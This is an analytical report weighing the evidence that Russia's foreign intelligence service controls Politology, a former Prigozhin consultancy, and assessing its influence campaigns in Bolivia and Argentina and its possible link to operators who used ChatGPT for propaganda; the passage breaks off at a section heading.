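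Prigozhin's son Pavel now controls gold, arms and drug operations in Africa, according to *500 mercenaries, $400M* (Avrahami, 2026). Politology reportedly went to the SVR instead. It is therefore reasonable to call Politology the continuation of Prigozhin's political consultancy, with the same managers but under different control. Calling it "Prigozhin's network" in 2026 suggests that his family or his business empire still controls it, and the evidence suggests otherwise.

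## Whether the SVR runs Politology

*Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, 2026), published on 14 February 2026, reports that the SVR took over Politology. This claim comes from a single consortium, made up of Forbidden Stories, The Continent, All Eyes on Wagner, the Dossier Center, openDemocracy, IStories and several independent Russian-speaking reporters. The consortium has good documentary evidence that Politology looked to the SVR for help, but it relies much more on unnamed sources for the claim that the SVR controls Politology.

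### The documents sent to The Continent

An anonymous source sent the 76 files to The Continent's editor-in-chief. They run to 1,431 pages in Russian and include strategic plans, staff biographies, campaign reports and accounts. Most cover January to October 2024, and the latest dates from 6 November that year. About 200 pages are expense reports, which include an order placed exactly a year after Prigozhin's death for 245 carnations, a flower Russians associate with mourning.

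The consortium compared the files with public sources and earlier investigations, and consulted European security sources. It also approached media outlets that appear in the accounts. One, Pulse Live Kenya, confirmed that the articles in question were paid posts, but said it doesn't always know who is ultimately paying. This corroborates the files only modestly, because Pulse had labelled the posts as paid content and a forger could have found them.

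All Eyes on Wagner also credit Ivan Klyszcz, the specialist on Russia in Africa, with helping to authenticate the files. He found the language natural and "professional but unpolished", and he had seen similar tables and paragraph formatting in Russian government files. A skilled Russian forger might also have reproduced these features, and Klyszcz himself called the files a true inside look at Russian policy only "if confirmed authentic".

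The files are very probably genuine. The routine paperwork would be harder to fake because the taxi receipts, plane tickets, vaccination certificates and invoices would all have to fit real people and addresses. Politology's own security staff also treated the leak as a real breach in a March 2026 memo, which All Eyes on Wagner obtained through a later leak in October 2026.

A genuine leak can still be selective. The security staff blamed the leak on Ukrainian, French or American intelligence, and such an agency could have held back files that didn't suit it. The journalists also relied on European security sources both to authenticate the files and to establish that the SVR had taken over, so those two parts of the case are not fully independent.

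### The SVR as a helper in August 2023

The leaked file with the most information about the SVR is a 54-page strategy paper called "Confederation of Independence". The paper is undated, but it describes events from the end of July 2023 in the past tense and treats 23 August, the day Prigozhin died, as still to come, so it was almost certainly written while he was alive.

They wanted the SVR's help in many countries. In the Central African Republic, they wanted it to get a Russian expert onto a United Nations panel and an agent of influence into the leadership of the UN peacekeeping mission. For Mali, they wanted it to share what it knew about French and American military plans in the Sahel. In Mozambique, it was to look into Rwandan business ties with the energy company Total. They also outlined a military takeover in Senegal, in which the SVR would arrange for official Russian forces to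 support the Senegalese army.

All Eyes on Wagner write that the SVR "is tasked" with several of these jobs, which taken literally would mean that Politology gave the agency orders. The paper is more plausibly a list of favours the consultants hoped for, and it does not show that the SVR agreed to any of them. All Eyes on Wagner accept that the SVR was only assisting at this stage.

IStories inferred from context that the abbreviation, which is never spelled out, meant the foreign intelligence service. This is a safe reading because few other bodies could plausibly supply foreign military plans and agents of influence.

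### A questionnaire about hidden payments

Layan and colleagues also consulted a document from outside the leak, prepared for a meeting on 15 December 2023 between the SVR and Politology's head, Sergei Mashkevich. It consists of questions from an agent "affiliated with the SVR" and Politology's answers.

The agent asked how Politology would spend the money it received "so that it looks normal to the (Russian) regulatory authorities", and which bank would receive transfers from "the Moscow account". Politology replied that it would use a "systemically important" bank and take steps to keep the funds from being frozen. It then asked for "a contact from the Service" to help open the account.

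This is the best evidence that the SVR intended to pay Politology and to hide the payments, even from other parts of the Russian state. Its origin is a weakness, because Klyszcz was commenting on the leaked files, and Layan and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the questionnaire or identified the agent. "The Service" could also mean the FSB, the Federal Security Service. But the FSB works mainly inside Russia, and Politology was already looking to the SVR for help abroad.

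### The route the money was meant to take

Five days after the meeting, on 20 December, two Russian companies signed a contract. All Eyes on Wagner's *Anatomy of deception* (2026) gives the fullest account of them. According to the consortium, the money was to move like this:

1. The SVR puts money into Intertechtrade LLC, a Moscow company that nominally sells computer and telecoms equipment.
2. Intertechtrade passes it to JSC Inter, a small consultancy in St Petersburg, in transfers and cash deposits small enough to escape the tax authorities' attention.
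3. JSC Inter pays suppliers or withdraws cash.
4. Politology pays its consultants, largely in cash.

The contract supports the second step because it links the two companies. Forbidden Stories obtained a page of it. The questionnaire also mentions JSC Inter, which ties the contract to the December talks. An invoice for a USB stick in the original leak gives a delivery address a couple of buildings from JSC Inter's, though that would prove little by itself.

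The evidence is weakest for the payment from the SVR to Intertechtrade. Layan and colleagues write that the SVR would "implicitly" send the money, so they are inferring the payment from the questionnaire and the timing. They cite no bank record of it.

Intertechtrade looks like a front. It shares its address with 438 other companies. Its director, Alexander Prokhorov, has a passport issued in 2020 but no record of train or plane journeys inside Russia, and his phone and tax numbers date from 2023. The investigators suspect he doesn't exist. But tax evaders and money launderers also use companies like this, so these details don't show who owns it.

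The founding dates are a little awkward for the consortium's account. JSC Inter was founded in April 2023 and Intertechtrade on 15 June, about a week before Prigozhin's mutiny, so neither could have been founded in response to his death in August. The SVR may have had a spare company, as intelligence agencies often do, or one or both companies may first have served another purpose.

### Politology's budget and the missing cash

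Politology spent about 660 million roubles in ten months of 2024. Press reports convert this sum differently, which can make one budget look like several. All Eyes on Wagner put it at $7.2 million and IStories at about $8.6 million. Peruchon and colleagues give 7.3 million euros in their summary and nearly $7.3 million in the body of the article.

Exchange rates probably explain most of the differences between these figures. The $7.2 million figure implies about 92 roubles to the dollar, and $8.6 million implies about 77, which is close to the rate All Eyes on Wagner used for other sums in February 2026. The euro figure may also be right, because $8.6 million is 7.3 million euros at about $1.18 to the euro.

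The accounts also differ on the period covered. Layan and colleagues give more than $7.3 million for January to September, whereas the others run to October. The consortium's monthly average of about $750,000 fits ten months better than nine.

The two companies account for very little of this money. According to the questionnaire, JSC Inter would lose its simplified tax status if it took in more than 251 million roubles a year, or 20.9 million a month. That monthly limit is less than a third of what Politology spent in an average month. JSC Inter's declared turnover for all of 2024 was 6.7 million roubles, about 1 per cent of Politology's ten-month budget.

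In the same year, Intertechtrade reported a loss of 6.7 million roubles and loans of the same amount. The match suggests that an unknown party lent Intertechtrade the money and that the money then went to JSC Inter.

Most of Politology's budget arrived as cash. In July 2024 alone it received more than 90 million roubles in cash, over four times JSC Inter's monthly limit. Either JSC Inter handled large sums that it left out of its accounts, or most of the money came by another route. All Eyes on Wagner see the low declared figures as part of the disguise. They may be right, but then the accounts can't confirm that the scheme paid for Politology's work.

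Peruchon and colleagues conceded on 14 February that a financial link between Politology and the SVR was hard to establish because Politology handled part of its budget in cash. Six days later, Layan and colleagues published details of the questionnaire and the contract. Those details greatly strengthen the case that Politology and the SVR planned a secret channel, but they do not strengthen the claim that the SVR supplied the whole budget.

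### Faddeev, Savelyev and the unnamed sources

The consortium names two SVR officers as Politology's supervisors. One, Dmitry Faddeev, is a 74-year-old general who was a deputy director of the agency by 2011. All Eyes on Wagner report that he now leads the group advising the SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin, on Africa, and that he was the agency's main authority on Prigozhin's circle. According to Layan and colleagues, he sets Politology's main strategic priorities.

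Ilya Savelyev reportedly handles regular contact with Politology's managers. He held diplomatic posts at Russia's mission to NATO, in Madrid and in Mumbai. Since 2023 he has directed a research centre on Africa and the BRICS countries and worked as an assistant to the rector of St Petersburg State University. Politology's head office is also in St Petersburg, which would make it easier for him to act as a go-between.

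There is reasonable evidence that Faddeev and Savelyev belong to the SVR. Faddeev appears near Naryshkin in a 2023 group photograph and for years was president of a sports club for SVR staff. Both men worked in a finance department of the foreign ministry that has long provided cover for intelligence officers. None of this connects them to Politology. All Eyes on Wagner cites "a reliable source" for Faddeev's part in the takeover and information that Forbidden Stories obtained for Savelyev's.

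The claim that the SVR took control of Politology depends on similar sources. European security sources told Peruchon and colleagues that by the end of 2023 the SVR had moved from supporting Politology to supervising it directly. These sources may have seen intercepted messages or heard from informants, so they could know far more than any journalist. But their governments have an interest in exposing Russian operations. Readers can't tell how many sources there were, or whether they were all repeating one agency's intelligence.

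The idea predates the leak, however. In September 2023, two officials from different governments told The New York Times that the SVR would probably absorb Wagner's propaganda and disinformation outlets aimed at foreign countries. They thought the defence ministry and the GRU could take the mercenaries, according to The Irish Times' reprint of the article, *After Prigozhin’s death, a high-stakes scramble for his empire* (2023). Many of the mercenaries did go to the ministry's Africa Corps, which makes the rest of the forecast more credible. But the officials were predicting a takeover three months before it reportedly happened, and the consortium's sources may have drawn on the same intelligence.

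The SVR was also moving into other parts of Wagner's business. All Eyes on Wagner found that Denis Pavlov, an SVR officer, took over the partnership with the Central African Republic's national police from Wagner's Vitaly Perfilev in September 2023. A takeover of Politology that December would fit this pattern.

### Funding, priorities and daily command

"Runs" could mean that the SVR pays for Politology, decides what it should do, or manages its staff day to day, and the evidence for each is different.

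| | Evidence from documents | Claims from unnamed sources or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Talks on disguising payments; a contract between two companies | The SVR supplied the money behind the contract |
| Priorities | Politology's requests for SVR help in 2023 | Faddeev sets the main priorities |
| Daily command | Politology's own managers direct its staff | Savelyev keeps in regular contact with those managers |

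Of the claims about the SVR's role in Politology, the claim that it funds the organisation has the strongest support, and the claim that it directs daily work has the weakest. Mashkevich and his deputies ran Politology both before and after the reported takeover. Most of its consultants appear to be independent contractors, and All Eyes on Wagner found little sign of standard employment contracts. The group's description of Politology as "fully internalised by the security service" is therefore hard to accept. A few days later, the group wrote more loosely that Politology had started to work "in concert with the SVR". IStories' sources said that the SVR "took the Company under its wing".

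On Healey's spectrum of state responsibility, an operation is "state-shaped" if a government gives some support but the group stays in control. Help from the SVR with intelligence and bank accounts would fit that description. If Faddeev does set Politology's priorities and the SVR pays for the work, the agency's responsibility is close to that of a government that orders a proxy to act. The questionnaire suggests a relationship somewhere between these two levels of responsibility. Politology negotiated practical arrangements like a contractor, but its client expected to know exactly how Politology would spend the money.

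The documents that describe the relationship date from August and December 2023, more than two years before Dark Clark's operators emailed schools in Lima. Layan and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Savelyev was still in touch with Politology's managers, but they again relied on unnamed sources.

Later coverage makes the SVR's control of Politology sound more certain but adds no evidence for it. FDD's *How Russia Used Influence Operations To Undermine U.S. Interests in Africa* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, cites "preparatory documents" for the claim that the SVR quietly took direct control in December 2023, but the questions and answers that Forbidden Stories quotes are about payments. FDD also points out that Politology had a motive to inflate its results because it wanted more money from the SVR. The leaked reports do exaggerate successes, which suggests that Politology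 had a sponsor to impress, but it would have had the same motive with any sponsor, not just the SVR.

### Responses from Moscow and other governments

Neither the SVR nor the people the consortium named answered its questions. Intelligence agencies seldom comment on such reports, so the SVR's silence is not an admission. In September 2023, before the reported takeover, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was asked about the future of Prigozhin's empire and replied, "This is none of our business at all". His denial was general and came more than two years before the documents became public.

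Argentina's government, like Angola's, has publicly accused people from Politology. In June 2025 its presidential spokesman said that two Politology representatives were leading a group of agents in Argentina on Russia's behalf. All Eyes on Wagner's account of this accusation does not mention the SVR, and the Angolan indictment points towards the defence ministry instead. All the officials the consortium cites in support of SVR control are anonymous.

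### The Kremlin's political bloc

The Presidential Administration, Putin's executive office, is another candidate for control of Politology. Klyszcz (2026), in *Back to the Shadows*, puts it at the top of Russia's covert political work in Africa. He writes that by 2025 Prigozhin's African media operations had partly come under Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. By then they amounted to little more than individual members of Prigozhin's staff. Klyszcz mentions civilian intelligence only in a footnote, as a reported backer of the part of Wagner that Prigozhin's son runs. The paper came out in the same month as the consortium's first articles, so he may have finished it before he saw the leaked files.

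Russian press reports from April 2025 suggest the same. According to Pertsev's *Kirienko and Prigozhin’s Legacy in Africa*, Kiriyenko's staff were to monitor politics in Mali, Chad, the Central African Republic and Libya and offer their leaders "political assistance". Politology worked in all four countries. Pertsev thought that Kiriyenko might enlist consultants from Prigozhin's African project, and noted that one of them had already taken part in Kremlin events.

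Both accounts may be true. The SVR answers to the president, so Kiriyenko's office could set policy while the SVR pays and supervises the consultants. Kiriyenko could also have hired a few of Prigozhin's people while the organisation stayed with the SVR. His office and the SVR could even be competing, although Klyszcz believes the Kremlin is trying to limit rivalry between agencies. The case for Kiriyenko depends on press reports about his plans and has nothing comparable to the December questionnaire. The SVR is therefore the more likely sponsor of Politology, but other bodies may also have a say in its work.

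Both accounts are mainly about Africa. Layan and colleagues write that Faddeev sets priorities "particularly for the African continent", and the list of countries for Kiriyenko's staff includes none in Latin America. But an internal Politology statement for August 2024 gives one combined cost, $340,000, for 516 articles, posts and videos across Africa and Latin America. If the SVR was supplying the cash that year, it was probably paying for work in Latin America too.

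## What Politology has done in Latin America

Politology was new to Latin America when it ran up that bill in August 2024. All Eyes on Wagner names only two Latin American countries, Argentina and Bolivia, among the places where Politology deployed teams in 2024 and 2025. Nearly everything known about how Politology works in the region comes from those two campaigns.

### When the network arrived

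Layan and colleagues wrote that the network had concentrated on Africa until seven of its specialists reached La Paz on 16 July 2024, almost 11 months after Prigozhin's death. Drawing on the same leak, the Rio Times' *Leaked Documents Expose Russia’s Propaganda Network Across Latin America* dates the network's entry into Argentina to February 2024, and Euromaidan Press' *A 26-year-old Russian flew into Argentina to break Milei* (2026) dates the launch of its campaign there to April. Both could be right, because Politology normally conducts surveys and makes contacts before turning to publicity. It probably opened its first Latin American office in Bolivia after starting its first campaign elsewhere in the region.

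"Prigozhin's Latin American network" is a misleading description, because even on the earliest start date, Prigozhin had been dead for more than five months. Managers who had worked for him in Sudan built the Latin American side of the business afterwards, and the head of their Bolivian mission, Dmitry Volkov, had run their information work in Mali. Most of the leaked files date from 2024, so a small project during Prigozhin's lifetime is still possible. But the August 2023 strategy paper was a plan for Africa. The US Treasury's description of Project Lakhta, the name for Prigozhin's online influence operations, lists audiences in the United States, Europe, Ukraine and Russia, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Argentina’s spies expose alleged Russian disinformation group* (2025).

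Other Russians were active in the region before Politology. Proekt (2019), a Russian investigative outlet, reported that consultants had gone to La Paz that year to help Evo Morales win a fourth term as president. They were working in the interests of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, which wanted to stay in Bolivia for the long term. *Russian Influence Campaigns in Latin America* (2023), a survey by the United States Institute of Peace, describes information campaigns that relied on Russia's few allies in the region and on friendly states such as Iran. A Russian influence operation in Latin America is therefore not necessarily Politology's, even if political consultants are running it.

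If the SVR took over Politology in December 2023, it was in charge throughout the Latin American expansion. *Inside the Propaganda Unit Sent by Russia to Help the Bolivian President* (Álvarez Jurado, 2026) describes it this way, but does not cite an SVR order or payment that specifically concerned Latin America.

### The mission to Bolivia

On 26 June 2024 a small group of soldiers led by the head of Bolivia's army, General Zúñiga, tried to seize the presidential palace but soon surrendered. When he was arrested, Zúñiga said that President Luis Arce had staged the uprising to make himself more popular. Arce vehemently denied it, but openDemocracy's *As Bolivia’s left fractured, the Kremlin sent ex-Wagner agents* recounts that his opponents repeated the claim. They included Morales, a former ally who was fighting Arce for control of their party before an election due in August 2025.

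Politology regarded Arce's government as friendly to Russia and its possible fall as a threat. The seven specialists reported that they had set up an "anti-crisis headquarters" and then a working group in the communications ministry within days of arriving. They planned to write speeches for Arce and senior officials, shape his re-election campaign and run focus groups in seven cities. They also wanted to serve as observers at the December 2024 judicial elections.

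The team prepared smear campaigns against Morales that drew on existing allegations of sexual harassment. It also tried to blame foreigners for the coup attempt and Bolivia's other problems. In one story, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was behind the coup attempt, and in another, the United States was backing an attempt to seize Bolivia's lithium.

Layan and colleagues report that the team bought 40 phones, 20 computers and 80 SIM cards for a planned permanent office of 15 to 20 people. That is at least two phones and four SIM cards per person, which would suit people running several online identities, though they might also have wanted spares for security. An October 2024 document contains a request for a manager, a translator and 20 foreign staff, with work to begin in November, but it doesn't establish that so many people ever came.

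It is much harder to tell how much influence the team had. The operatives wrote that they had recommended a "purge of the government" on 23 July and that Arce "decided to make changes" on 1 August. Álvarez Jurado could not verify that the recommendation led to the changes, and Bolivian civil society groups had also been calling for a reorganisation. The operatives had personal reasons to claim credit for the changes. Volkov and the two managers above him, Sergei Mashkevich and Sergei Klyukin, were seeking Russian state decorations for their "contribution to the stabilisation" of Arce's government.

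Nobody on the Bolivian side has confirmed the team's account to the consortium. Arce's lawyer, Jaime Tapia, declined to discuss the allegations, saying he had represented Arce only since December 2025, and forwarded the questions to members of the cabinet, who did not reply. The Kremlin's spokesman had called the coup attempt "an internal Bolivian affair" a few weeks before the Russians landed. The plans, staff biographies and equipment purchases fit together, which is strong evidence that the mission took place, but the claim that it changed anything in La Paz depends on the accounts of people who wanted medals for it.

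Politology failed in its main aim in Bolivia. Arce announced in May 2025 that he would not stand again, and the centre-right candidate Rodrigo Paz won the presidency in October. In December the Bolivian authorities arrested Arce in an embezzlement case. Politology left the country by the end of the year and sent the seven specialists elsewhere, according to information that Forbidden Stories obtained. In April 2026 an opposition lawmaker, Edgar Zegarra, cited the investigation when he demanded that Bolivia's foreign minister answer questions in congress about foreign interference, but this added no new evidence.

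### The articles placed in Argentina

In Argentina, where the government was hostile, Politology instead aimed to discourage support for Ukraine, damage President Javier Milei's standing and stir up trouble between Argentina and Chile. Milei had invited Ukraine's president to his inauguration in December 2023 and called off Argentina's plan to join the BRICS group.

Politology worked mainly through the press. Forbidden Stories reported that the leaked spreadsheets list about 250 articles in more than 20 online outlets between June and October 2024, at a total cost of roughly $280,000. Prices ranged from $350 to $3,100 and averaged about $1,100. In August 2024, Argentina was Politology's largest target, ahead of every African country.

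Many of the articles dealt with real complaints about Milei's spending cuts. Others were made up, including one about expensive collars for Milei's dogs and another claiming that he had sent saboteurs to attack a Chilean gas pipeline. Outlets that ran the articles about real complaints might not have noticed anything unusual, since many Argentines were making the same points without being paid.

The best evidence for the campaign is its fake authors, of whom the consortium identified at least four. Universities named in their biographies had no connection to them, and their portraits were stock pictures, AI-generated faces or photographs of identifiable Russians. Buenos Aires Herald's *Leaked documents allege Argentine outlets paid to push pro-Russia content*, a sceptical review of the investigation, points out that reporters could check all this without the leaked files. The Russian photographs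 are especially useful evidence because a local lobbyist inventing a columnist would have little reason to choose them.

The payments are less certain, because the spreadsheets do not establish who received the money or whether anyone did. Some articles appear twice, and staff may have inflated the prices, which Forbidden Stories attributes to "endemic corruption" in Russia's propaganda system. Inflated prices would mean that the campaign cost less than the spreadsheets record, but staff would still have needed some real articles to show their employer. A further $343,000 reportedly went on intelligence gathering and field coordination, but openDemocracy did not publish those records.

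Under the slogan "Argentina does not need a foreign war", Politology planned banners and 89 murals in Buenos Aires. Peruchon and colleagues report that in August 2024 it claimed credit for a banner against aid to Kyiv at a first-division match in the Libertadores de América stadium. The Herald places the banner at a Copa Libertadores match, probably because the stadium and the tournament have similar names. Photographs show that the banner and murals existed, but they too come from the internal documents, whose writers sometimes took credit for other organisations' work. Politology could have photographed and claimed a banner that someone else made.

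### What the Argentine outlets replied

The consortium spoke to 15 of the outlets, and all denied receiving Russian money. Most said the articles had come from agencies, consultants or other intermediaries, and several admitted publishing them without proper editorial checks. Two people told openDemocracy that they had been paid to run some of the articles. The reporters could not identify the payers or connect them to Politology. According to Euromaidan Press, intermediaries had said the money came from Argentine businesspeople "worried about national industry".

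These replies are compatible with the leaked spreadsheets. Using a middleman with a patriotic story would let Politology buy space from editors who did not know Russians were involved, so an editor's honest denial is weak evidence of where the money came from. It also means that nobody has traced a payment from St Petersburg to a newsroom in Buenos Aires.

The Herald has an interest in the matter because its owner, Grupo Indalo, also owns three of the named outlets, C5N, Ámbito and Diario Registrado, all of which began internal audits. But the investigators had themselves raised the Herald's main objections.

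Milei's government also had an obvious reason to believe the worst version of the story, since it could then dismiss critical coverage as Russian-funded. bne IntelliNews' *Argentina revokes press credentials amid probe into alleged Russian disinformation network* (2026) reported that on 6 April 2026 the government withdrew press credentials from journalists at several of the outlets. Officials called the step preventive, while the Buenos Aires press workers' union called it "direct censorship against critical journalism". Milei attacked the Herald by name, although the newspaper does not appear in the documents.

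The campaign achieved little. Argentina joined the group of countries coordinating military aid to Ukraine in June 2024, just as the articles began to appear, and Milei's party gained strength in the 2025 midterm elections. Argentina later abstained on a United Nations resolution demanding Russia's withdrawal, after Donald Trump's second administration had distanced itself from Kyiv. Euromaidan Press concludes from the abstention that the Kremlin "got what it paid for", but Milei's wish to stay close to Washington is a simpler explanation.

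### Training for content creators

An article in The Rio Times also attributes to Politology a training programme that may be unrelated to it. Its opening summary includes among the network's activities the training of more than 1,000 content creators in Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Further down, the article cites as its source a separate report by the Digital News Association, published on 1 April 2026. That report linked the training to the Russian state, and part of it to RT en Español, the Spanish-language service of Russia's state broadcaster.

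The Russian embassy in Colombia denied that Russia trains influencers to spread disinformation. Whether or not the denial is true, the training programme shouldn't be counted among Politology's methods unless someone shows that Politology's staff took part. Russian state media operate openly and have their own reasons to train people who might share their material.

### The accusations against Andriashvili and Yakovenko

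Argentina's government had accused Politology long before the leaked documents became public. On 18 June 2025 the presidential spokesman, Manuel Adorni, announced that the intelligence service, SIDE, had identified a group of Russian residents working for Moscow under the name La Compañía. SIDE identified five Russians, according to Meduza's *Argentina says it uncovered Russian spy ring suspected of disinformation efforts* (2025), but Adorni named only two, Lev Andriashvili and his wife, Irina Yakovenko. He accused Andriashvili of arranging funding and cultivating local contacts. The group allegedly produced social media content, ran focus groups, tried to influence local organisations and collected political information.

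Adorni described these as findings from declassified intelligence but did not publish the intelligence. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found a LinkedIn profile that appears to be Andriashvili's and lists a job in sales and exports for a lubricants manufacturer in St Petersburg. The job could be a cover or his real source of income.

Andriashvili denied the allegations in a written reply to openDemocracy, saying that he and his wife had never contacted Argentine media, journalists or politicians and had no connection to the organisation. The couple left for St Petersburg soon after Adorni named them but came back in October 2025, and they were still living in Buenos Aires when the consortium published its Argentine findings in April 2026. The government had publicly called them foreign agents, yet they could return and live there undisturbed, which suggests that its evidence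 was weak or couldn't be used in court.

SIDE said in April 2026 that it had reported the network to the courts and prosecutors in October 2025, but openDemocracy's *Russia tried to discredit Milei in Argentina* says there is "no trace of any such report ever having been made". By May 2026 none of the alleged local operators had stood trial.

The Herald notes that the consortium identified the couple from Adorni's announcement, not from the leaked documents, in which the coordinator for Argentina is a different man, Aleksey Shilov. His internal profile credits him with an operation "to discredit the pro-Ukrainian policy of Argentina's leadership".

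Politology's security memo of March 2026 offers some support, because its author did not suggest that the Argentine authorities had picked the wrong people. All Eyes on Wagner write that the breach described in the memo enabled the arrest of employees in Argentina, but the sentence they quote mentions only accusations, and there is no report that the couple were arrested.

The Argentine authorities also disagreed with the journalists about who was in charge. According to the Buenos Aires Times, they believed Andriashvili and Yakovenko were linked to the GRU, not the SVR. They may have been relying on what they knew of Prigozhin's old connections, since they also equated La Compañía with Project Lakhta. They may equally have had evidence about this couple. Their announcement supports the claim that Politology was active in Argentina, but not the claim that the SVR ran it.

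### Two detentions of Dmitrii Novikov

In September 2025 the Dominican Republic detained another Russian, 25-year-old Dmitrii Novikov, at his home in the resort of Bávaro. Prosecutors said he directed a "network of cyber influence" linked to Lakhta or La Compañía, according to an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, *Russian held in Dominican Republic over disinformation network* (2025). They alleged that he posed as a mixed martial arts fighter, received money and instructions from associates abroad, and moved funds through cryptocurrency accounts. They also said they had seized evidence connecting him to firearms sales, according to En Segundos' *Ministerio Público desmantela red de desinformación en Bávaro* (2025).

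Nothing suggests that a Dominican court ever tested these allegations. Euromaidan Press reports that the Dominican Republic deported Novikov that same month, while The Record's *Argentina to expel Russian citizen suspected of running disinformation network* reports that the authorities released him without a public explanation. Both accounts could be true if he was released and then deported, but he did not stand trial in either.

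Novikov arrived in Argentina from Istanbul on 12 April 2026 as a tourist. Police and intelligence officers watched him for about two weeks and arrested him on 1 May at a house in Lanús, south of Buenos Aires. The security minister, Alejandra Monteoliva, called him "a threat to the democratic order". Judge Julián Ercolini ordered him held until his expulsion, and the migration authorities barred him from returning because he had misrepresented the purpose of his visit. The expulsion and ban were immigration measures, which require much less proof than a criminal conviction for running an influence operation.

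Neither Euromaidan Press nor The Record cites a leaked document that names Novikov, so Euromaidan Press goes beyond the evidence when it states that he "ran" Russia's biggest Latin American operation of 2024. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, citing Dutch military intelligence, linked his network to Russian intelligence services and Wagner, but Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the center did not name a particular service.

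If Novikov does belong to Politology, his arrest makes it less certain when the network left Argentina. Forbidden Stories reported that it had left in November 2025, but Novikov turned up five months later. He could have been rebuilding the operation or following up old contacts, or the network may never have left completely.

### What the Russian embassy answered

Russia's embassy in Buenos Aires called the June 2025 accusations against Andriashvili and Yakovenko "malicious defamation" and said it had never been in contact with them. When the consortium published its findings in April 2026, the embassy dismissed them as "a forgotten story" that others had inflated the previous June. It said the reports offered no facts or evidence and were meant to damage relations between Russia and Argentina.

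The embassy's response had some merit in June 2025, when Adorni had released little besides names and photographs. Its answer to the consortium is weaker, because it did not explain the spreadsheets or the invented authors. Its denial of contact with the couple may well be true, since a covert network has good reason to avoid its country's embassy.

### Politology's methods in the region

Politology followed a similar sequence in each target country, according to Peruchon and colleagues. Its staff surveyed public opinion, identified politicians and other people with local influence, and approached them. Then they launched a campaign and paid local media to spread it. The Bolivian and Argentine operations both followed this sequence, though one served the government and the other attacked it.

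The evidence for the individual methods varies a good deal:

| Method | Best evidence in Latin America | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing authors | Four false bylines, which reporters checked with universities and image searches | The checks do not identify who invented them |
| Placing articles through intermediaries | Spreadsheets with links to real articles; two people who admitted being paid | Nobody has traced the money to Politology |
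| Spreading fabricated stories | Published articles that match the internal lists | The stories' origin depends on those lists |
| Staging banners and murals | Photographs in internal reports | Politology could have claimed other people's work |
| Advising a friendly government | Detailed plans and staff records from Bolivia | No confirmation from Bolivian officials |
| Polling and political research | Internal plans; a similar description from Argentine intelligence | Common practice among political consultants |

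Neither Álvarez Jurado's account of Bolivia nor the Herald's review of the Argentine evidence describes forged official documents. Politology did use them in Africa. In Namibia in 2024, it circulated a fake letter in which Britain appeared to be secretly financing the opposition. IStories reports that Politology's staff boasted of 1.7 million views and of forcing the British ambassador to deny the story on national television.

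## Whether Dark Clark was Politology's work

The fake British letter in Namibia resembles the "leaks" that Dark Clark's operators drafted with ChatGPT, but many propagandists forge documents. OpenAI had more specific reasons to suspect a connection. The operators claimed credit for a false story about President Javier Milei's dogs and for graffiti in Buenos Aires, both of which others had already linked to Politology. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. If these clues are weak, Lautman has little reason to link Dark Clark to the SVR.

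### The Cartier collars

In the false story, Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. The story made him look like a hypocrite because in 2024 he was cutting budgets and laying off public employees, as Álvarez Jurado (2026) recounts in an article on Politology's Argentine campaign.

The consortium that studied the Continent leak appears to have been the first to tie the story to Politology, in April 2026. Its evidence was Politology's spreadsheets, which list the collar story among the articles placed between June and October 2024. An outlet did publish the article, but the spreadsheet entry shows only that Politology paid for it or told its employer that it had. Politology could have paid the outlet to repeat a rumour that somebody else had started.

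Politology's activity in Argentina became public in June 2025 through the Argentine government's accusations, which Novaya Gazeta Europe reported in *Argentinian intelligence uncovers Russian influence and disinformation network* (2025). Politology's connection to the collars seems to have become public more than nine months later.

Other Russian propaganda has used the same theme and even the same jeweller. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska’s $1.1m Cartier haul* examines an earlier fake in which Ukraine's first lady spent foreign aid on jewellery. A Russian writer with no connection to Politology could easily have thought of putting Cartier collars on Milei's dogs. However, the popularity of the theme does not explain why Dark Clark's operators claimed the story about Milei's dogs.

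"Claimed credit" could mean credit for inventing the story, for getting it published through contacts, or for helping it spread. The memo's exact words would help show which, but Lautman does not quote them.

### The graffiti in Buenos Aires

It is less certain that the operators and Politology claimed the same graffiti. Lautman says the operators claimed "anti-Milei graffiti". The leaked documents describe 89 planned murals with the slogan "Argentina does not need a foreign war", and Odessa Journal calls Politology's graffiti anti-Ukrainian. Both descriptions could refer to the same graffiti, because the slogan attacks Milei's support for Kyiv. But graffiti about pensions or layoffs would also be anti-Milei, and Politology is not known to have painted any on those subjects.

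The consortium's Argentine findings also appear to be the first public attribution of the murals to Politology. The evidence is weaker than for the collars because it consists of internal plans and photographs. The Buenos Aires Herald complains that the consortium's only source for the role of Politology's Argentine coordinator is his internal profile, and the attribution of the murals has much the same problem.

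Both groups claimed responsibility for graffiti in Buenos Aires, and both had a record of taking credit for other people's work. Argentine activists had their own reasons to paint slogans against Milei. If activists painted these slogans, both groups' claims were false, and the overlap shows only that both were looking for successes in the same city.

A matching detail that nobody had published would make the clue much stronger. For example, if the operators' memo gave the murals' addresses and these matched addresses in the leaked files, an outsider would be unlikely to have guessed them.

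### When the operators made their claims

The date of the claims matters most. If the operators claimed the collars and the graffiti before April 2026, an outsider would have had to pick, from all the attacks on Milei, two that later turned up in Politology's private records. One match could easily be luck, since those records list about 250 articles and a group that claimed several anti-Milei stories from 2024 might well name one of them. Two matches, one of them graffiti rather than an article, would be harder to explain by chance.

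After April 2026 it was easy to find out what Politology had done in Argentina. MercoPress (2026), for example, summarised the campaign in English on 4 April. Someone reading about the investigation could have learned about the collars and the graffiti at the same time, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

Lautman does not date the claims. The operators were still at work in May 2026, when by their own account they emailed the schools in Lima, so they could have made the claims after reading the consortium's findings. But a group trying to impress its boss would do better to claim something recent than two-year-old successes, particularly if newspapers had just attributed the old work to somebody else. Old successes belong in a summary of a unit's record or in a contractor's pitch for more money. Even a late claim therefore fits people who had worked on the Argentine campaign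 slightly better than it fits strangers.

OpenAI's records may show whether ChatGPT or an operator first brought up the collars. According to BlackSeaNews, the operators asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could pass off as their own. The claim about the collars is some evidence of who the operators were if an operator brought them up unprompted, but not if ChatGPT suggested them in reply to such a request.

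### The questions about Politology and Wagner

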